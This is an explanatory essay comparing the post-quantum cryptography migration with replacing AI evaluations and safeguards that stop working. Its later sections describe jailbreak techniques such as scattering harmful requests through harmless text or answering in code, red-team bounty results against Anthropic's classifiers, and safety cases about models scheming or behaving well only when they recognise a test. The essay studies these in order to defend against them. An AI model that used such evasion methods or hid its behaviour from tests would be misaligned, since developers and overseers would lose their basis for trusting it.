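The current migration, away from RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves, is harder than earlier ones because it replaces every public-key algorithm and not just one. NIST finalized the schedule on 27 October 2026 in IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. It will deprecate the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, from 2031 through 2035 the owner of the data has to assess the risk of an old algorithm and decide whether to keep using it.

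Barker and colleagues had written that in 2031 NIST would disallow public-key settings with 112 bits of strength, but press accounts of the final report give 2035. NIST had planned since 2005 to require at least 128 bits by 2031. Many organisations would then have had to move from 2,048-bit RSA to a longer key and, a few years later, to a post-quantum algorithm. The new schedule lets them move directly to a post-quantum algorithm.

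Sensitive federal systems have less time. Trump's order 14412 told OMB to set deadlines for "high value assets" and high-impact systems. Two days later, OMB issued memorandum M-26-15, which gives the same priority to other systems with highly sensitive data.

| Date | What has to happen | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | New commercial systems support quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
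| 2 January 2030 | Support for TLS 1.3 | Other federal agencies |
| End of 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment | Priority federal systems |
| End of 2030 | Compliance with NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones | Government contractors, under a planned rule |
| End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | Priority federal systems |
| 2035 | Migration complete | All remaining federal systems |

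National security systems have separate rules. By 2030, the government will phase out equipment in them that can't run the new algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. For all other systems, OMB set out five phases: planning and discovery in 2026 and 2027, pilots up to 2028, key establishment up to 2030, signatures in 2031, and the remaining systems by 2035. Agencies also have to identify systems that can run neither a post-quantum algorithm nor a hybrid, and replace or shut those down first. In the last phase, OMB allows for "the availability of commercial offerings", so the pace depends partly on vendors.

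According to MeriTalk's account of a NIST report, past migrations have taken 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use in information systems. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so the same pace would lead to full use between 2034 and 2044. Only a migration near the fast end of that range would meet the 2035 date, and the priority systems have little more than six years for key establishment and seven for signatures. NIST writes that the deadlines "leave little margin", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*. The 10 to 20 years cover the adoption of a new algorithm, and the old one can stay in use after that, as Triple DES did.

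Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 date "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, pointing to adversaries who record encrypted traffic now. That is a strong argument for moving key establishment earlier, but a much weaker one for signatures. An earlier date alone would not speed up migration, because most agencies still lack a complete inventory.

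### Encryption far ahead of certificates

Web browsers have moved much faster than governments. In March 2024, *The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2024) reported that nearly 2% of TLS 1.3 connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange. Later figures aren't strictly comparable because they count web traffic from people and leave out automated programs. By that measure, the share rose from 29% at the beginning of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) to 52% by the end of that year, according to Cloudflare. It passed 65% in April 2026 and reached 73% in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. With automated programs included, the share was lower, at 57.3% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which used Cloudflare's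 data.

Cloudflare runs the server side of these connections and turned the feature on itself. A few browser makers control most of the other side and update their products automatically. The 73% therefore reflects decisions by perhaps half a dozen companies, and it is weak evidence about websites that Cloudflare doesn't handle. On connections between Cloudflare and its customers' own servers, where thousands of owners have to act separately, only 18% of servers support post-quantum key exchange. That is still far more than the 0.8% that preferred it in January 2025, though supporting a method is easier than preferring it.

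Cloudflare tests each customer's server in advance to learn which key-exchange methods it accepts, then opens the real connection with the most secure one (Cloudflare, *Automatic Key Exchange*, 2026). This removes the wait for owners to change a setting, but it can't add an algorithm to a server whose software doesn't support it.

The move to post-quantum certificates has hardly begun. IT-Administrator reported that the 73% of connections with post-quantum encryption still use classical certificates. The first kind of post-quantum certificate that browsers will accept is due in early 2027. Cloudflare says it deliberately put encryption first, to protect traffic that someone may already be recording. The executive order sets deadlines for encryption and certificates a year apart, which Cloudflare considers a fair reflection of what is available.

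The new signatures are also large. An ML-DSA-44 signature is more than six times as long as a 3,072-bit RSA signature, according to figures in a presentation by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST. Regenscheid lists satellite navigation and communication between vehicles among the uses that may lack the bandwidth for them.

A larger obstacle is that a website gains almost nothing by switching to post-quantum certificates before other sites do. When a browser and a server both support the hybrid key exchange, their traffic is immediately safe from later decryption, whatever other sites do. A post-quantum certificate gives no such protection while browsers still accept the old kind, as they must for the many sites that haven't moved. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old-style certificate in the site's name, and the browser would accept it. The site has to send larger messages from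 the first day but benefits only when browsers stop trusting the old algorithms.

Slides on westerbaan.name describe two ways to get the benefit of post-quantum certificates sooner. In the first, a site tells the browser that it will always have a post-quantum certificate from now on, and the browser refuses anything else. This doesn't protect the first visit, and the site breaks if its owner later moves to a hosting company without such certificates. The second uses the public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. If authorities issued separate certificates for old browsers and for old servers, the owner of an updated site could check the logs for a certificate that should not exist. This works only if the logs themselves resist quantum attack.

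Google and Cloudflare have settled on Merkle Tree Certificates, a design that also deals with signature size. An authority arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree, hashes them in pairs up to a single value at the top, and signs only that value. A browser that already holds the signed value needs only the hashes along one path to check that a certificate is in the batch. For a million certificates, the path has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, so the proof is about 640 bytes, roughly a quarter of one ML-DSA-44 signature. Browsers without a recent copy of the top value still need the larger signatures. Cloudflare plans to issue these certificates for free from early 2027, and most other large browsers have announced support.

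Cloudflare is applying to become a certification authority, according to its *Support for modern cryptographic algorithms in Workers*. It would then both run the servers and issue the certificates for many sites, and would have one fewer organisation to wait for. In April it planned to finish its migration in 2029. In December it moved the date up to the end of 2027, citing progress in AI-assisted research and a joint statement by US agencies on 2 December. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019, so even a company with unusual expertise and control of its own network will have needed eight years.

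### Delays that better design would have shortened

Better formats would have saved the most time. If payment networks had labelled each encrypted PIN with its algorithm and allowed for a longer one, banks could have introduced AES one machine at a time. The delay caused by building in a fixed algorithm is easier to measure in TLS. Its designers made the hash function in signatures negotiable in 2008, three years after the first warning about SHA-1, but browsers continued to accept the versions with SHA-1 built in until 2020.

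If a server had kept a daily total of the algorithms its clients offer, its owner could have seen years earlier how many people relied on the old one. In the hypothetical shop, the same records might show that 2,000 of the 3,000 devices are one model of barcode reader from one supplier. A phone call to that supplier could then do more than years of waiting.

Certification authorities could shorten their part of the delay by creating the next root before they need it. A television sold in 2026 with a post-quantum root in its list, and code to check the signatures, would not block the change in 2036. Few manufacturers will include either unless asked, since buyers don't notice the difference. Validation would go faster if a vendor kept all its cryptography in one small module behind a stable interface, because a new algorithm would then require retesting only that module.

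RC4 shows the limits of design, because servers had a better cipher available for 13 years and still accepted RC4. Software makers could change the default by giving each old algorithm an end date, after which it stops working unless an administrator turns it back on. Owners would then have to knowingly choose to keep using it. But a hospital scanner that nobody has looked at for years would also drop off the network on that date, perhaps in the middle of a working day, so vendors would need to show warnings for months beforehand and make the switch easy to find.

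## Replacing AI evaluations that no longer support a safety claim

AI developers also rely on tools that weaken with time, and some last only months. These tools include evaluations, which test an AI system's abilities or behaviour. OpenAI recommended a coding evaluation to other developers in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. When an evaluation can no longer support safety claims, a developer has to find out which of its claims depended on it and what can replace it. This work resembles a cryptographic migration, and some of the same methods help.

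### Safety cases and the evidence in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one for a highly capable AI system. It has four parts:

- Objective: the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year.
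- Argument: the system lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, even if somebody tries to use it that way.
- Evidence: evaluation results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how far the system could improve.
- Scope: who can use the system and how, and how much it may improve before the case lapses.

The sketch's scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond those margins, the developer has to write a new case.

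When an AI evaluation stops supporting a safety claim, the system may be just as safe as before, but its developer has lost a reason to call it safe. A broken cipher, by contrast, lets attackers read the messages it protected.

### How an evaluation expires

An evaluation can fail as evidence in four main ways, some more dangerous than others for a developer who claims that a model lacks a harmful ability.

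| Cause | Effect on the score | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach the test's ceiling | Strong models all score near the top | The test can no longer show that a model falls short |
| Questions or answers leak into training data | Too high | False alarm |
| Scoring rejects correct answers | Too low | False reassurance |
| The model recognises the test | Possibly too low, if the model holds back | False reassurance |

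Scoring can also accept wrong answers, which makes a model look more capable than it is. But on a test of good behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, a score that is too high falsely reassures the developer. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get such a score.

When a model recognises a test, the problem is especially hard to deal with, because the questions and the scoring may both be sound. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own, because this requires both great skill at concealment and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances), and the model lacked at least one of them. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They pointed out that situational awareness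 makes an AI product more useful, so the developer is working to increase an ability whose absence supports its safety claim. They wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Evidence from a sound test can also expire when the system changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this evidence decay. A company may connect its AI system to new tools, or the supplier may update the underlying model without notice. The old result then describes a version of the system that is no longer in use.

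### Two coding tests that failed within months

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report or change request in a public software project. The model receives the report or request and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI abandoned this version, which it had created in August 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company audited 138 problems that one of its models hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different name failed.

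A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. Some models had also seen the answers. When OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because leaked answers raised scores and faulty tests lowered them, nobody could tell whether a given score was too high or too low.

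OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced as a harder test that was more resistant to leaks. OpenAI had checked it for leaked answers and found fewer, but its announcement didn't report an audit of the hidden tests. The old benchmark's hidden tests had been a large part of its problems.

Models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in eight months. OpenAI then carried out the missing audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents investigated them under human supervision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3%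 must have passed some of them, because passing every sound task would give only 70%. This was possible partly because some hidden tests checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs.

Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI uses coding scores in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

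### Corrections to FrontierMath and METR's time horizons

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Corrected scores weren't yet available, so for a month anyone who relied on the benchmark knew its scores were suspect but not how wrong they might be.

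The second version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The first version remains available. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose while the order of the models stayed broadly the same, and Epoch also ran the new version on some older models. The old errors had therefore made models look weaker than they were. In a test of a dangerous ability, the same kind of error would have made models look safer than they were.

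METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR assumes that a model's chance of success at a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks.

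In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it estimated these two numbers. The calculation contained a penalty for large values of β, which made the curves too flat and the horizons of strong models too long. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The tasks and the models' answers had not changed, so a reader could not have explained the new result from a record that identified only the tasks.

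METR's test is also close to the limit of what it can measure. Its current set of 228 tasks includes only 31 that take a human eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. Since 8 May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Choosing different tasks can change the result more than the March correction did. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspected the drop came from a few tasks of a kind the model does well. Comparing results with and without public tasks is a useful way to spot a possible leak into training data, but it can't prove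 one.

### Identifiers: exact versions

A TLS 1.2 cipher suite did not specify the length of the Diffie-Hellman prime, so the same identifier covered both strong and weak connections. AI benchmark names omit much more. "SWE-bench Verified" means 500 problems at OpenAI but 484 at Epoch AI, which uses only the problems that work on its computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch also made a major upgrade in February 2026 to its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Scores from before and after the upgrade have the same benchmark name.

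A useful identifier would name the exact model and give separate version numbers for the tasks, scaffold, scoring and statistical method. METR (2026) reported in January that when it moved to new testing software, GPT-4o's time horizon on the same old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this may be chance, but two of the five models scored significantly better under the old software. Hardware can also affect results, which is why the Center for AI Safety published its computing setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

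Identifiers work well for AI evaluations, as they do in cryptography, but even an exact version number has to come with the number of attempts and a margin of error. Correct implementations of a cipher produce the same bytes from the same input, key and settings, whereas a model can pass a task one day and fail it the next.

### A registry with a status for each version

IANA's registries keep old entries and mark those that programmers should no longer use. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposes something similar for benchmarks, which are evaluations that many developers run to compare scores. It uses "deprecate" more strongly than NIST does, to mean that developers should stop using a benchmark for current and future models. Deprecation can be partial, with the faulty tasks corrected or removed, or complete. In either case a report should give the reasons,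 a timetable, any replacement, and advice on how to read past results.

This last item matters for safety cases because a developer has to know whether a release it approved last year still has support. Epoch provides part of what such a registry would need. It labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and its May notice amounted to a status of "under review".

Companies would have less reason to use a registry of evaluations than programmers have to use IANA's. Programmers use IANA's numbers because their software can't otherwise communicate, but a company can publish a benchmark score without consulting anyone. San Joaquin and colleagues also note that companies have little reason to retire benchmarks on which their own models lead. They suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for safety-critical abilities and require companies that sell models in the EU to update their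 documentation when a benchmark is added. This would give companies a reason to follow the registry, at least in the EU, and developers could appeal against a listing.

An evaluation's status would also have to depend on what it is used for. A test that the strongest models have mastered may still show that a small model lacks an ability, whereas a cipher that an attacker can break is unsafe for nearly every new use.

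### An evidence register

A cryptographic inventory lets a company find every system that uses RSA. An evidence register would let a developer find every safety claim that uses a particular evaluation. *R-BED* (2026) describes one in detail. For each piece of evidence it records the claim, the test, the exact configuration of the system, the conditions of the test, the owner, the uncertainty, a date for review and the events that would invalidate it. An entry, with invented contents, could look like this:

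| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't attack a well-defended company network without an expert's help |
| Evidence | 31% on Network Test, tasks 2.1, scoring 1.4, ten attempts per task |
| System tested | Model 5.0 with web search and no other tools |
| Depends critically on | The model and its tools |
| Depends slightly on | The wording of its standing instructions |
| Review by | 1 March 2027 |
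| Invalid if | Any task leaks, or the model gains a tool that can run programs |
| Decisions that rely on it | Public release of model 5.0 |

In the *R-BED* design, each evidence record states which components it depends on and how strongly. That dependence and the size of a change determine whether it is enough to note the change, a person has to confirm that the evidence still holds, or the developer has to repeat the test. The owner of the entry above could approve a small edit to the instructions in an hour, but would have to run Network Test again if engineers gave the model a tool that can run programs.

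Such a register should be easier to complete than a cryptographic inventory, because the developer writes its own safety claims and doesn't have to search old devices for them. Indirect dependence will be harder to record. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its tests, states that if a model stays below the early-warning threshold for a critical level of ability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach that level. Those later models depend on an evaluation of an earlier one, so the register has to list them too.

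Papers disagree about how long an entry should last. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that the interval between tests should depend on the measured rate at which each kind of evidence decays, not on the calendar, but few developers could measure that rate today. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cautions that age alone is a poor guide, since a new model may barely change one score and cross an important threshold on another. It offers its own scheme as a way to decide what needs review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aviation certification, calls for a review after certain events or a maximum interval, with a named person who starts it. That combination suits AI evaluations best at present. Reviews need to respond to events because OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-bench Pro after five months, before an annual review would have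 taken place, and they need a maximum interval because nobody can list every event in advance.

### Dynamic safety cases

When a register shows that a claim has lost its support, somebody has to revise the argument. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases to make this partly automatic. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a dynamic safety case links claims to current measurements of the system, called safety performance indicators, so that the developer can update the case as the system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

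Lee and colleagues turn the idea into a reusable pattern for updates. The developer claims that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update, and supports the claim by showing that it followed a controlled procedure, that the new version does no worse than the previous one on safety tests, and that the indicators stay within preset limits. All the evidence is dated and linked to earlier versions.

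Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and every update lowers this by one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 requests, chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so each update passes. After ten updates the model refuses 85%. Comparing each version with the original would catch the decline, as would fixed limits on the indicators if the developer doesn't relax them. The pattern has not yet been tested on such a decline in practice, because the paper's only case study, an AI system that helps assess bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern.

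### Running the old and new tests together

When a test expires, its replacement needs an equivalent threshold. Suppose a company adds extra protection to any model that scores 50% or more on a 100-task hacking test. Some of the answers have leaked, so the company writes a new test with 100 harder tasks. It runs the new test and the old tasks that haven't leaked on the same three models. The table shows two possible outcomes for the new test.

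| Model | Old test | New test, outcome 1 | New test, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 25% |

In outcome 1, the models rank in the same order on both tests. The old threshold of 50% is halfway between the old scores of B and C, so the company can set the new one halfway between their new scores, at 32.5%. On 100 tasks, chance typically shifts a score in that range by about five points, so a cautious company might choose 28%. A later model that scores 35% would then get the extra protection, although the same score on the old test would not have triggered it.

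In outcome 2, B and C change places. The same calculation gives a threshold of 32.5%, but the company would now protect B and clear C, reversing the old test's decisions on both. No other threshold reproduces the old decisions, because at 25% or lower the company protects both models, and above 40% it protects neither. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 15-point gap is more than twice the usual random difference between two such scores.

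The company has to find out why the order changed. C may have trained on old tasks that the company wrongly believed were secret. Or the old test may consist of finding single flaws, which C does well, while the new one requires a model to combine several steps, which suits B. Until it knows, the company can run both tests and protect any model that either one flags. A threshold of 25% on the new test would flag B and C, but also some models that don't need protection. Running both tests resembles a hybrid key exchange, in which the connection stays secure unless both methods fail, except that a second test can also add false alarms.

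METR carried out an overlap test when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. It ran the new set on 14 of the 33 models for which it had old results. Among the seven whose old and new figures appear together in its comparison, the changes ranged from a fall of 57% to a rise of 55%, but the models' order stayed the same. Suppose a company had set a threshold of two hours on the old scale, between OpenAI's o3, which went from 94 minutes to 121, and GPT-5, which went from 138 to 214. The equivalent on the new scale is nearly three hours, so keeping the two-hour figure would have unintentionally made the company's rule stricter.

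METR couldn't repeat the test on every old model, partly because some were no longer available. Developers therefore need to run the overlapping tests before they retire old models, much as the owner of a signed document must add a stronger signature while the old one is still trustworthy.

### Whether two evaluations can share a definition

The main objection to this comparison is that evaluations lack the shared definition that makes ciphers interchangeable. A program that uses Google's Tink library can accept any "Aead" because every cipher of that kind must meet the same definition. Roughly, an attacker without the key can learn nothing about a message except its length, and can't alter it unnoticed, with any practical amount of work. By contrast, one hacking test may measure the discovery of flaws and another endurance over many steps, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other,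 as in outcome 2.

Even a revised version of the same test can measure something slightly different. METR acknowledged that its new tasks probably came from a different range of difficulty, and accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". People also misread what a single test measures, and METR (2026) has had to explain that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work on its own.

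The written safety claim should serve as the common definition. It should describe an outcome, as Buhl and colleagues require of a safety case, for example that the model can't attack a well-defended company network without an expert's help. A claim that the model scores below 50% on a certain test would have to be replaced along with the test. When the claim describes an outcome, each evaluation is evidence for or against it, and replacing an evaluation doesn't change the developer's promise.

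AI safety claims are also closer to cryptographic ones than they first appear. Nobody has proved that AES meets its security definition. Cryptographers trust it because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and the definition specifies what would count as a break. A precise safety claim can likewise specify what would count as a counterexample. DeepMind's case included the claim that humans under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, and its reviewers looked for counterexamples. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which required no skill at concealment. One faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.

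*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also shows how imprecise present safety claims are. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below that figure. The reviewers also found it unclear whether the claim covered only the model or its tools and safeguards too, and which staff would use the model. Two evaluators could reasonably design tests of such a claim that give conflicting results.

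A precise claim gives the company in outcome 2 a way to proceed. Its claim concerns a whole attack on a defended network, so a test that requires several connected steps is closer to it than a test of finding single flaws. B's high score therefore deserves more weight than the old result that cleared B. The company shouldn't reuse the old threshold. It could have experts attack a realistic practice network with and without help from models of different strengths, then set the new threshold below the score at which a model's help starts to make the difference. That costs far more than running two tests on three models, and the experts would still have to judge whether the practice network was realistic enough.

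## Replacing AI safeguards that stop working

An expired evaluation takes away a reason to call a system safe, but a failed safeguard is more urgent because people may already be using the system to do harm. Safeguards against misuse often fail because of a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a model to give help its developer meant to prevent. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, so developers have to keep changing their safeguards, and some safeguards are much easier to change than others.

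### From filters to published weights

Filters are the easiest safeguards to replace. A filter, or classifier, is usually a smaller AI model that reads the user's request and the main model's answer and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. It runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can swap it without changing the main model, much as an administrator swaps a provider in OpenSSL. Users don't have to install anything.

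Anthropic made such a change to Claude Fable 5, its flagship public model, in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around one of the model's safeguards against hacking. Lacsina's *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* reports that Anthropic changed the layer around the model and left the model itself essentially the same.

Replacing a filter differs from replacing a cryptographic provider in two ways. A new provider of AES must give the same results as the old one, but two filters that follow the same rules will still classify some requests differently. Some filters also read the main model's internal signals instead of its text, so the developer has to retrain them for each new model.

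Access rules define who may use a model and for what, and usage monitoring looks for misuse in the records. They resemble the policy that specifies which algorithms a cryptographic provider allows, and a developer can often change them with a setting. But enforcing a rule about users requires information about them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

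Behaviour that developers train into the model is harder to change. To make a model refuse a new kind of request, the developer has to train it further and retest it, because training can alter other behaviour too. The closest parallel is an industrial sensor whose maker has to replace the whole software image to change one algorithm. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers has only one copy to update.

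Trained refusals are also weak on their own against determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a random tenth of the prompts that outside testers wrote to get past Anthropic's filters. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against a model with it. Adding filters on requests and answers cut the success rate to 0.5%. The testers had disguised many of their questions, so training may do better against plainly harmful ones.

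Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't replace any safeguard in the copies that people have downloaded. Those people can run the model without a filter and train it to stop refusing. A chip with a fixed algorithm is less of a problem, because it keeps applying that algorithm whatever its owner wants. The developer can only put better safeguards in the next model, so before it publishes the weights, it needs to ask how dangerous the model would be without any safeguards.

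### What better filters cost

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could patch a filter quickly instead of trying to build one that never fails. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each type, and the researchers retrained a filter on these and on harmless requests. This cut the success rate of attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit came from the variations, as about 12% of attacks still succeeded with the single examples alone, compared with 1.3% after the full set.

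Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using written rules that list harmful and harmless kinds of content in ordinary language. Under the rules for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is harmless, while explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is harmful. A model without safety training wrote examples of each kind, and the researchers translated, reworded and disguised them to produce training data. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

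Anthropic built two versions of the safeguard, and the best results for safety and for convenience come from different versions. To test a strict prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product.

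The later version was practical. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without filters. The outside testers did not attack this version.

Anthropic's next version dealt with two weaknesses in this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. The new filter therefore reads the answer together with the question, which took 50% more computing. To reduce this, the researchers added a probe, a very simple calculation on signals that the main model already produces. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computing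 and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores.

In the table, a serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Testers' attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers (older design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
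| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older design added about as much computing as the 2025 system did, the last design adds less than 1%. The evidence for this reduction in computing is stronger than the evidence for a gain in safety. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious attacks, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The three newer designs together had eight serious attacks in nearly a million attempts, which is better evidence of progress because the old rate would have produced 18 or 19. However, the testers' questions and rewards changed between rounds. Experts working outside the rewards programme also found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions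 in a field, for the design that uses a small filter and a larger one, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but this overstates the drop, because their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of real requests. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

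### Refused requests and lost connections

Retiring an old cryptographic algorithm cuts off people whose devices can't use the new one. Tightening an AI filter similarly cuts off people whose harmless requests look dangerous. At 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals a day, some of them justified.

These refusals affect some users more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in wrong refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and the probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged harmless science questions more often than the external filters did. A chemistry teacher could meet a refusal every day while most users never see one. Developers should measure refusals separately for groups such as chemists and programmers, just as a website owner would want to know if the last old devices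 all belong to one hospital.

When a browser can't connect, it shows an error, and its owner can fix the problem permanently with an update. But a chemist whose question the filter blocks can only reword it, which is also what an attacker does.

### From a reported weakness to a fix

Peng and colleagues measured response speed by the number of examples needed, so their study doesn't show how many days a response takes. It covers retraining the filter, but somebody also has to notice the jailbreak, collect an example, and test and install the retrained filter.

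In the Fable 5 case, the model was back 19 days after the government's order. The order came on 12 June, three days after the launch. Anthropic built a new filter, the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July. The whole process took somewhat longer, because Amazon's researchers had reported the weakness before the order. It also included negotiations with officials, so building the filter may have taken much less time.

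Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure comes from Anthropic and covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence that the filter will block the next one. The company accepted that the filter would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often. Before the launch, Anthropic had arranged thousands of hours of testing by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but a narrow one from Amazon's researchers was enough to trigger the order.

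Whether 19 days is fast enough depends on what an attacker can do in that time. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid patching suits cases where each failure does little damage, for example because an attacker needs many answers to succeed. If a single answer could cause serious harm, patching afterwards is too late.

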